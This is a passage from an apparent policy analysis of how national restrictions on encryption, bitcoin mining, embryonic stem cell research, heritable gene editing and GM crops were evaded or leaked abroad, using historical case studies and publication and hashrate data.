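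Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, encryption in the United States was almost entirely a government matter. Then academics with public funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how this alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It then warned an engineering society that a conference on cryptography would break the rules on exporting arms. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review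 of research.

For about two decades, the US government classified encryption products as munitions. Companies couldn't sell strong encryption abroad unless the product allowed for a spare key that the authorities could request. By the 1990s, most products for export had to use keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, so a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in about 13 days. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values, too many for any computer to search.

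In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email and soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years on suspicion of illegal export, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export controls applied to software but not to printed books, so foreigners could lawfully buy the code in print.

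This distinction was hard to defend, and people soon challenged it in court. The engineer Philip Karn had permission to export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing code from the same book. A federal judge dismissed his challenge in 1996. That year, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, a different federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could do so. In 2000 another appeals court, ruling on a challenge by the law professor Peter Junger, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

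Commercial pressure had probably become just as serious a problem for the controls. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed secure connections, and Vermeer says the restrictions were harming American software companies. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. At the end of that year, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single review.

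Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or phone, so a rule that weakens the standard product affects millions of people who don't know the rule exists. Companies that sell such products openly are also easy to find and fine, unlike an individual who copies a file.

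Whether this counts as success depends on whose messages the government wanted to read. If it wanted to read ordinary foreign communications, it gained years of easier access. But the motivated users who got strong encryption anyway may well have been the ones who worried the security agencies most.

The weaker products also caused harm in the United States. Vermeer reports that the controls slowed the adoption of encryption there, even though strong encryption was legal, and that American companies lost market share to foreign competitors. Some technical standards kept an option for weak "export-grade" encryption long after the controls had ended, which led to security flaws that were still being discovered in 2015. In 2023, researchers found related weaknesses in a radio standard used by public safety organisations in many countries.

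### Equipment and money: China's Bitcoin miners

Equipment is likely to move more slowly than software, because machines cost money to copy and must be transported. Bitcoin mining is close to the easiest case for moving equipment. The machines are small, standard products that need little skill to run, and the coins are digital, so they don't need to be shipped. A miner can start again almost anywhere with a building, an internet connection and cheap electricity. Investors can also buy new machines for a site abroad instead of moving old ones.

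China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban of June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated it at 75% in September 2019, 65% in April 2020 and 46% in April 2021, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021). Some of the decline may not be real, because the Centre added data from a mainly American source in early 2021.

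The Centre measures computing power in exahashes per second, where one exahash is a billion billion of the calculations that miners perform. The world total fell to 57 on 27 June 2021, recovered to 194 by 21 December, and set a record of 248 in February 2022. Officially, mining in China stopped in July and August 2021. The American share rose from 10.6% in January 2021 to 21.8% in June and 35.4% at the end of August. That made the United States the largest mining country (Mathis, 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner*).

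The industry recovered within six months of losing its largest host, which is very fast. Finding places to plug in the machines seems to have been harder than moving them. More than half of American mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that cheap electricity, available sites and friendly laws attracted miners there. A permissive country may become less permissive once a large part of an industry arrives. Kazakhstan had 18% of world mining in August 2021 but couldn't supply enough power. After repeated blackouts, its government raised taxes on miners and began to act against unregistered ones. By mid-2026, Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten.

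### How researchers locate a hidden machine

Nobody counts mining machines directly, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of mining from data sent by a few mining pools. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares out the coins. The pool can see each miner's internet address, which normally reveals the country. The Centre receives the reporting pools' totals for each country and assumes that the rest of the world's mining has the same distribution. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, these pools have had only 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China.

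The method gives wrong locations when miners disguise their IP addresses. One pool's data showed so much mining in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that the Centre redistributed it among other provinces. Hiding normally means using a more distant, slower connection, and a slow miner sometimes loses a reward to a faster one. Miners therefore have little reason to hide until a government bans mining, which is when researchers most need accurate data.

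The error was probably large, judging by the figures for September 2021. Reported mining in China jumped in one month from zero to 30 exahashes per second, or 22% of the world total. The Centre doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites so quickly. The world total implied by its figures rose from about 121 in August to 137 in September. Since the Chinese figure rose by 30, reported mining outside China must have fallen by about 14, even though miners were supposed to be moving there. That fits the Centre's suspicion that many miners had only been hiding, and suggests that nearly half of China's reported recovery consisted of machines that had been running there all along. The sample covered about a third of the network, so some of the drop could also be statistical noise.

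By January 2022 China's reported share of Bitcoin mining was 21.1%, or about 40 exahashes per second. More recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Its Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools with information on machine sales and the software that runs the machines, according to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Because the two series use different methods, a small change between them means little.

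Luxor estimated China's share of global hashrate at 14.1%, or about 145 exahashes per second, in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), published that October. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), an industry newsletter, took this as confirmation that mining had never entirely left the country, and pointed to hidden mines in the western region of Xinjiang. The latest figure, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is 12.2%, or about 115 exahashes per second. China still ranks third, behind the United States and Russia. Philpot attributes its decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, although a low Bitcoin price was also leading owners around the world to switch off old machines.

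A country's share of the world's mining can fall even as the amount of mining there grows. China's mining computing power in October 2025 was more than three times what it had been in January 2022, and about three quarters of what the whole world had before the ban. The number of machines need not have tripled, since newer ones perform far more calculations, but owners were still investing in new equipment despite enforcement. Mining that continues under a ban can also be legal. In Venezuela, which reaffirmed its ban in May 2026, the state runs most of the mines.

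### Which route sets the pace

The three cases differ in ways that affect how well a government can slow them down:

| | Skilled textile workers | Encryption software | Bitcoin mining machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Years of training | Almost nothing | The price of a new machine |
| Tacit skill needed abroad | A lot, but the workers bring it | Very little | Little |
| Ease of moving | One sea voyage, if they are willing to leave home | Immediate | Weeks or months, plus a site with enough power |
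| Ease of detection | Low, because a skill is invisible | Low for private copies, high for commercial products | Moderate, because the machines use a lot of electricity but owners can disguise their location |

Many technologies require information, people and equipment, and the one that takes longest to obtain determines the delay. Suppose a foreign company could get a design in a month, the machines in six months and experienced staff in two years. If it starts on all three at once, it will be ready in two years. A government that delays the machines until month 18 will not delay the company, which will still be waiting for staff, but delaying the staff by another year will delay the company by a year.

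That calculation assumes that the company can't use one route to make up for another, which it often can. Hague didn't need to bring a spinning jenny to Philadelphia because he could build one there, and a good mechanic could do that alone. A scientist who isn't allowed to do an experiment at home can work on it with colleagues abroad, without emigrating. Smuggled seed can be grown to produce more seed, so a small shipment can be enough. Equipment that no emigrant could rebuild is much harder to replace. The blog post on Britain's controls makes this point about the machines used to make computer chips, including AI chips. Those machines contain thousands of parts from several countries.

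## Restrictions on ethical grounds: embryonic stem cells and heritable gene editing

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and many American scientists collaborated with colleagues abroad afterward. The research stayed legal in the United States, while some other countries prohibited parts of it, so the field can be used to compare funding restrictions with bans. Dozens of countries prohibit heritable gene editing, a related technology, so scientists have fewer places to work on it.

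### The American funding restriction

A stem cell can copy itself and produce specialised cells. Adult stem cells produce the cell types of the tissue they come from, such as blood. Embryonic stem cells can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to study human development and treat disease. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists can grow these cells into a cell line, a population that keeps dividing and that laboratories can share.

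Deriving a new stem cell line normally destroys an embryo a few days old. People who believe an embryo has the moral standing of a person regard this as killing, whatever the medical benefits. Others accept research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but object to creating embryos for research. Using an existing line destroys no further embryos, which made a compromise possible. From 9 August 2001, the federal government funded research on lines that already existed, but not on newer ones. Companies, charities and states could still pay for either.

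In 1995, Furman, Murray and Stern explain in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so Thomson had relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, was preparing to fund work on existing stem cell lines when Bush took office and put its plans on hold. Bush's policy therefore released federal money for this research for the first time, and was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had come to expect.

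*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a finding that only 21 of the 78 approved lines qualified for research and that scientists actively used only four. Laboratories that also worked on newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything with federal funding. President Obama lifted the restriction on 9 March 2009.

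### A fall and a recovery

Furman, Murray and Stern estimated the restriction's effect on American research with a difference-in-differences study of citations. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001, and 51 important papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had made a breakthrough in each field in 1998, but the restriction applied only to stem cells. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted how many papers by American authors and how many by foreign authors cited each group. They used the counts for RNA interference to estimate how the balance between American and foreign stem cell research might have changed without the restriction.

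After 2001, American stem-cell research was 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was about 21%, too small to distinguish from zero with these data.

The shortfall was already 51% in 2001. An announcement made that August can't be the main cause, because Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty about funding around the 2000 election. The study also measures American output relative to foreign output, so any extra work that the restriction prompted abroad would inflate the estimated American loss.

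Some American scientists avoided most of the damage. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Output from the 25 top universities fell by about 33%, compared with 46% at other institutions, and then recovered almost completely. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. But private money may be able to replace public money only at a few institutions, and only in small fields, according to the paper.

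### A count with no overall loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) later concluded, in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, that the restriction had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and assigned each paper to every country where it had an author. American scientists had contributed to 34% of these papers, compared with 31% of papers on other stem cells and 34% of papers on RNA interference.

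State funding probably contributed to the recovery. States provided $250 million for the field in 2007, and output rose quickly in those that had started funding it early, such as California and Massachusetts, while it fell in states that never did. Some of that gap might have appeared anyway, because states with strong life sciences were more likely to offer money. State funding also can't have started the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005.

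The two studies are compatible, largely because of timing. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers, about 2% of their total, from the five years after Thomson's breakthrough. Those years include the whole period in which Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall. Even if the restriction had prevented 20 American papers by 2003, adding them back would raise the American share of all the papers by less than one percentage point.

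The studies also define the field differently. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cite Thomson's, which scientists can do without working with embryonic stem cells. They therefore captured a wider group of researchers, some of whom may have lost interest when funding looked doubtful. Moon and Cho report that, in earlier studies, American performance seemed to decline when researchers counted papers citing Thomson, but not when they counted papers about work that derived or used the cells. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, likewise saw no decline in the American contribution. The treatment of joint papers explains little of the disagreement, because Furman and colleagues got similar results when they counted every paper with an American author.

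### The work that the restriction targeted

The fall was also sharper in research on deriving new cell lines than in the field as a whole. Moon and Cho counted papers on derivation separately from papers on how the cells specialise and on medical uses. From 2002 to 2005, the United States accounted for 13.9% of the derivation papers but 29.7% of papers in the whole field. Its share of derivation papers then rose to 27.3% in 2006–2008, while the restriction was still in force.

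These percentages are based on very few papers. The United States had five derivation papers in 2002–2005, compared with about 11 expected from its share of the whole field. Its 25% share of derivation papers before the restriction came from only two papers, so a before-and-after comparison means little.

The pattern of collaboration is better evidence that scientists worked around the rule. Between 1998 and 2008, 70% of American papers on deriving stem cell lines had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% of American papers on how the cells specialise. Both kinds of work needed similar skills, and the scientists doing them had access to the same foreign colleagues, but only the work of deriving lines was ineligible for federal money.

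The restriction may have affected scientists' choice of cells for longer than it affected how much they published. Researchers kept preferring a few of the approved lines after 2009, and many blamed the old funding policy. But according to *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, scientists outside the United States also preferred a few lines, so American funding rules can't be the whole explanation.

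### Countries that constrained the research itself

Vakili and colleagues also classed ten countries as constrained, because laws or cultural norms held back research on human embryonic stem cells, and 34 as flexible, which here means permissive. The constrained countries published far less than their strength in similar fields would suggest:

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
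|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |

Germany let scientists use existing human embryonic stem cell lines but not derive new ones. It had 4% of the papers on these cells, about half its share in the comparison fields. Italy prohibited both activities and had 1%, compared with 4% of papers on other stem cells and 2% on RNA interference. American scientists who lost federal support could look for another funder, but Italian scientists couldn't legally do the work in Italy even if they had a willing funder.

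The comparison has weaknesses. A country whose people dislike embryo research might have produced little of it even without a law. Researchers also disagree about which countries were constrained. Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained, while the other two studies classify it as permissive. But the gap remains without Japan, as the constrained countries' share would be roughly 7%, compared with 19% and 15% in the comparison fields.

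The same table helps to explain whom Americans worked with. From 2002 to 2010, American stem-cell scientists had co-authors in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that collaboration offered a hedge against the restriction at home. But permissive countries also produced about 4.9 times as many papers on human embryonic stem cells as constrained ones did, and only about 1.5 times as many in the comparison fields, so Americans may have worked more with permissive countries simply because more of the field's research was done there.

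### Whether the world did less research

Neither study measures whether the world total fell. Shares add up to 100%, so when some countries publish less, the others' shares rise even if no work moves abroad.

Suppose that, without the restrictions, 100 papers on embryonic stem cells would have been divided in the same way as those on other stem cells: 28 from constrained countries, 29 from the United States and 43 from permissive countries. If the constrained countries wrote only 9 of theirs and nobody wrote the other 19, the world would have 81 papers, and the shares would be 11%, 36% and 53%, very close to the real distribution. But scientists elsewhere could also have written all of the missing papers, leaving the total at 100 and the constrained countries with 11, so the data fit leakage of either zero or 1.

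Furman and colleagues estimate how stem-cell research grew relative to research on RNA interference, apart from the extra effect on the United States. For 2002–2007, they put it 8% above the expected level, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 44% to a doubling. Interviews by Dominique McMahon, which Vakili and colleagues quote, show some sign of leakage. People in China, India and Brazil told her that American reluctance had made the field a good one to enter.

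Opponents of embryo research care less about the number of papers than about the number of embryos destroyed, which the studies didn't count. If they only wanted to keep their federal taxes from funding research on new stem cell lines, the policy achieved that from the first day, regardless of what research was done in Israel or California.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. Doctors already use gene editing to treat sickle-cell disease, but that treatment alters cells that play no part in reproduction. Critics of heritable editing worry that descendants would inherit any errors, that rich parents would buy advantages for their children, and that other parents would feel they had to do the same.

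In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. It also fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, and revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Because the punishment came after the births, it could only deter others.

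More than 70 countries ban heritable gene editing, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by illuminem. More than a hundred others may have no explicit ban. In the United States, Congress has attached a rider of about 100 words to its spending bills every year for about a decade. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the rider prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Editing embryos in a laboratory with private money remains legal, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Jewish World Review.

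### Patients who cross borders

A fertility patient can get round a national ban by travelling abroad for treatment, without a whole industry having to move. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. To avoid passing on a mitochondrial disease, doctors move the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. American rules didn't allow a pregnancy from such an egg, so Zhang's team transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico.

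Only one step of the treatment had to take place in Mexico, and the child could then live anywhere. Wealthy patients might travel for embryo editing in the same way, and one competent clinic in a permissive country could serve people from all over the world. This makes treatment much harder to contain than research, which requires years of work by people who want to live near their laboratory.

### The companies testing the prohibition

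In 2025, investors began to test the consensus against heritable editing. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo. Its backers include the heads of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Long told the broadcaster KQED that Preventive was considering doing the research elsewhere, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denies the allegations and says it does only pre-clinical research.

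Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, considered trials in Honduras, including gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, an economic zone with loose rules on clinical research. Bootstrap Bio and its competitor Manhattan Genomics both closed in late 2025. A report posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict.

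Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 and promised to operate only in the United States. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published in the campaign group's newsletter, Biopolitical Times, reports that she hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get round the federal prohibition. She also wants to offer mitochondrial replacement, which would still need new legislation. In September 2026 the company was testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

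A company could implant an edited embryo long before anyone knew whether it was safe to do so. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a meeting in California in June 2025 that with enough money someone could probably implant an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said that month that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy thought it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks.

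### Does a shared prohibition work differently?

When many countries prohibit the same work, researchers have fewer ways to continue it abroad than stem-cell researchers had. American stem-cell researchers could work with scientists in Britain, Israel or Canada, and permissive countries together produced over half the field's papers. A company that wants to create an edited baby has fewer well-equipped partners to choose from, and the doctors and scientists it recruits may risk their careers.

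Private licence terms reinforce the laws. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, licenses two newer editing methods that cause fewer errors because they don't cut through both strands of DNA. Undark reports that the institute's written licences forbid their use for heritable editing. A company that moved to Honduras and used the methods on embryos there would still be breaking its licence, although a company willing to ignore American law might ignore a contract too.

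Even when countries share a ban on heritable gene editing, a single clinic can still bring about the birth of a gene-edited child, so the ban can keep the number of such births very low but can't guarantee that it stays at zero. With embryonic stem cells, by contrast, no individual laboratory made much difference to the total amount of research.

It is also hard to know how much of the restraint is due to the prohibition. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, a problem called mosaicism. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure that the rest are healthy. Most prospective parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one without it. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass one of 19 single-gene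 disorders to every embryo. Demand for cleverer or taller children could be much larger, but many genes influence those traits, and experts doubt that editing would work well. A company might therefore hold back even if the practice were legal everywhere.

Research on embryos that nobody intends to implant has continued. In 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported editing human embryos with a newer method. Congress bars federal money for such work, so the team used funds from a research institute in Prague, a Korean fund, a New York foundation and a company. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, and the team called clinical use premature. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such editing in American universities, and that the Columbia team may have broken it.

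The legal prohibition could weaken too. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might relax it, because the administration supports fertility treatment and dislikes regulation. The rider also lapses if Congress omits it from one year's spending bill. Public opinion might not prevent a change. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that majorities in all 20 countries it covered supported editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, although in 16 of them a majority also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

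Scientists generally agree that heritable gene editing is not yet safe enough to use in human pregnancies, and the organisers of the 2023 international summit added that public debate was unfinished. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped to organise the summit, thinks the technology is "getting there". Convincing evidence of safety from one laboratory would weaken the safety argument for a ban in every country. Governments would then have to decide whether their other objections were enough to keep the ban, and they may decide differently.

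## Restrictions on environmental grounds: genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Any farmer can sow genetically modified (GM) seed, whereas editing embryos takes rare skills, so a ban on GM crops has to work on a very large number of people. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, and a Brazilian court suspended the approval of GM soybeans in 1999. EU farmers have grown very few GM crops since. Brazilian farmers smuggled in seed and planted roughly two million hectares, and their government then allowed the crop. Germany banned nuclear power, also largely for environmental reasons, and compliance was complete.

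### The crops and the objections to them

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's DNA to give it a new trait. Almost all GM crops now grown are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both, as Hansen and Wingender (2022) explain in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field. Insect-resistant crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and produce a toxin that kills the larvae of certain insects. Large-scale commercial planting began in 1996. Soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed make up more than 98% of GM production.

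Opponents of genetically modified crops feared harm to health and the environment, and objected to companies such as Monsanto patenting seeds. Hansen and Wingender consider the health fears unfounded and report a scientific consensus that the crops are good for the environment on balance. Some environmental questions are still open. The French food safety agency Anses, in its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), asks for closer monitoring of teosinte, a wild relative of maize that grows in Spain. Teosinte can cross with Bt maize, and the hybrids can produce the Bt toxin, which might help insects become resistant to it.

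### Europe's halt and the opt-outs

From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, because a group of governments blocked approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. This amounted to a moratorium, although no law required it.

Hansen and Wingender attribute Europe's resistance to GM crops partly to timing. The crops arrived during the mad cow disease scandal, when Europeans had little trust in food regulators, and the EU's slow procedure gave campaigners time to organise. Timing also mattered in South America, where Bolivia and Colombia allowed risk assessments and field trials to run at the same time and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required the assessments and trials to run one after the other, and its attempt to approve GM crops failed.

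The EU had approved the insect-resistant maize MON810 in April 1998, just before the halt, and it is still the only GM crop that farmers in the EU may grow. In 2015 a new directive let member states opt out of growing GM crops, and 19 did so for all or part of their territory. Nine did not opt out, according to Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain. Only two of the nine, Spain and Portugal, grow MON810.

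Farmers in seven countries could plant MON810 but don't. Guerrero calls it obsolete and explains that it is worth buying only where the corn borer, a caterpillar, is a serious pest. National bans did stop some planting; French farmers, for example, grew more than 20,000 hectares of MON810 in 2007, the year before France banned it. But the lack of any newer approved crop probably matters more today than the opt-outs.

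The area in the EU is tiny compared with the world total:

| Year | EU, hectares | World, million hectares |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (EU), 2019 (world) | 121,000 | 190.4 |
| 2023 | 48,225 | About 206 |
| 2024 | 70,317 | 209.8 |
| 2025 | Almost 70,000 expected in Spain | 216.0 |

The 2018 figure comes from *Long-term Adoption of GM Maize in Spain and Portugal* (2019) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes these crops. ISAAA's world figure for 2019 appears in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025). The later world figures come from the market research firm AgbioInvestor, as given in its *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) and in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The two series don't match exactly. ISAAA's count for 2024 was 218.7 million hectares, about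 4% higher than AgbioInvestor's, according to Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*.

In 2024 the EU had about 0.03% of the world's area of genetically modified (GM) crops. Its GM area had fallen by 60% between 2018 and 2023, but not because of the opt-outs. The law did not change in that period, and Guerrero attributes the low point to a shortage of water in reservoirs, which led Spanish farmers to plant less maize of any kind.

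### Brazil: soybeans from across the border

Brazil's biosafety commission approved Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans in September 1998. Greenpeace and a consumer group sued, and in 1999 a court suspended the approval before anyone had legally planted the crop.

In neighbouring Argentina, about 90% of soybeans were already herbicide-tolerant by 2001, according to *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress. Monsanto had no patent there and the government didn't enforce its seed law, so Argentine farmers saved seed from each harvest and sold it cheaply on a black market. Some farmers in one district of Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, heard about the good yields and fetched a little seed from Argentina to try. By the 2002–03 season, farmers were planting herbicide-tolerant seed on practically all of the district's 66,000 hectares of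 soybeans, according to a farmer interviewed for a story in the newspaper Dawn.

In March 2003 Brazil's agriculture ministry estimated that about 6 million of the country's 49 million tonnes of soybeans were GM and illegal, according to Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003). At 2.8 tonnes a hectare, the yield Schnepf uses, they would have covered about 2.1 million hectares, more than 17 times the legal GM area in the EU in 2018. The US Department of Agriculture estimated the national GM share at 10–20%, and some traders thought it was 30%. Schnepf cites an estimate of 80% for Rio Grande do Sul.

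The ban failed completely in Rio Grande do Sul, but it may still have held back most of the crop nationally, although people usually call it a complete failure. In 2003, 80% of American soybeans and nearly all of Argentina's were herbicide-tolerant. If Brazil would otherwise have reached the American level, planting of 10–20% implies a national evasion rate of only about 13–25%. Brazil would have started later than the United States, though, so it might not have reached 80% by then, and the true evasion rate could be higher.

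The ban also hurt seed producers who obeyed it. Their association in Rio Grande do Sul told the news agency IPS that its members had hoped to keep 19% of the local soybean market but were losing all of it.

Brazil's government might have tolerated illegal planting for longer if it hadn't needed to export the harvest. China, the largest importer of soybeans, had decided to accept GM soybeans only from countries that had approved them, and in January 2003 it rejected Brazil's application. In late March a presidential decree allowed farmers to sell the illegal harvest at home and abroad, but any soy left after January 2004 was to be destroyed (Osava, 2003, *Sales Open for Illegal GM Soy*). In September, with planting about to begin and the courts still undecided, a second decree allowed farmers to sow GM seed they already had. Vice-President José Alencar hesitated for three days before signing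 it, and admitted that it "contradicts Brazilian legislation", according to IPS.

Brazil's environment minister opposed legalising GM crops and its agriculture minister wanted it done quickly, but both agreed that enforcing the law would mean burning the crop and imprisoning its growers for one to three years, which would greatly harm Brazilian farming. Brazil's Congress passed a permanent biosafety law in 2005. Twenty years later the country had 70 million hectares of GM crops, second only to the United States.

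### Why seed is hard to contain

Smuggled seed can multiply quickly. By Schnepf's figures, planting a hectare takes about 75 kilograms of seed and yields about 2,800 kilograms, enough to plant 37 hectares the next year. If farmers saved everything, the seed from one hectare could plant about 52,000 hectares after three harvests. Farmers sell most of what they grow, but even if they keep only a tenth for planting, the area nearly quadruples every year. At that rate, border guards who catch nine smugglers out of ten delay the crop's spread by less than two years.

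GM soybeans also look like other soybeans, and farmers need no new skills to grow them. Brazilian farmers had another reason to plant them, because they paid Monsanto no fee, while American farmers paid an estimated $7.44 per 50-pound bag.

Farmers can replant saved soybeans because the plants mostly fertilise themselves and produce nearly identical offspring. Commercial maize, however, is usually a hybrid of two parent lines, and seed saved from a hybrid gives an uneven, poorer crop, so farmers buy new seed every year. A regulator can then monitor the seed companies instead of the farmers, which probably makes Europe's restrictions on maize easier to enforce than Brazil's ban on soybeans was.

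### India: the cotton that came before its approval

That protection has limits, because India's illegal cotton was also a hybrid. Shah (2005) reports in *Local and Global Elites Join Hands* that thousands of farmers in Gujarat, Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka grew an unapproved insect-resistant variety called Navbharat-151. A local company, Navbharat, supplied the seed at least three years before the government approved any Bt cotton. Estimates at the time put the area in Gujarat at roughly 10,000 hectares in 2001, far less than in Brazil.

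The Indian government declared Navbharat's Bt cotton seed illegal in 2001, but small producers, especially in rural Gujarat, began making their own new Bt hybrids, according to CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania. They needed only some plants that carried the gene, other cotton to cross them with, and people who knew how to pollinate by hand. The ban might have stopped the spread of Bt cotton if Navbharat had been the only possible supplier.

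In 2002 India's government approved Bt cotton from a company part-owned by Monsanto. Local copies of the technology remained illegal but kept competing with the approved seed. By 2019 the country had about 12 million hectares of GM cotton, based on the country shares that Barbosa and colleagues report.

Herring (2007) argues in *Stealth seeds* that unapproved seed in India and Brazil spread outside the control of companies as well as governments, and that this helped poor farmers more than the official routes would have. That is a reason to welcome the evasion if the crops are safe, but a dangerous crop that spread this way would have been very difficult to recall.

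### How European rules discouraged planting elsewhere

Europe's restrictions also led some countries that export to Europe not to grow GM crops, which counters the usual worry about leakage. Hansen and Wingender report that many African countries ban them out of concern for their exports to Europe. Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 but withdrew the permission immediately because honey producers feared losing their European customers.

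This makes leakage negative. If a European ban removes 10 units of planting in Europe and persuades exporters to forgo another 3, leakage is −0.3 and world planting falls by 13 units.

It is difficult to say how much of Africa's caution about GM crops comes from trade. The pattern across crops fits the trade explanation. Growers can export GM cotton fibre, which isn't food, without special permission, and most of the crop's potential has been realised. GM maize, which people and animals eat, does need permission, and most of its potential has not been realised. But people may simply worry more about what they eat than what they wear, and African governments have their own voters and campaigners. European ideas about GM crops also spread to Africa, along with European trade rules.

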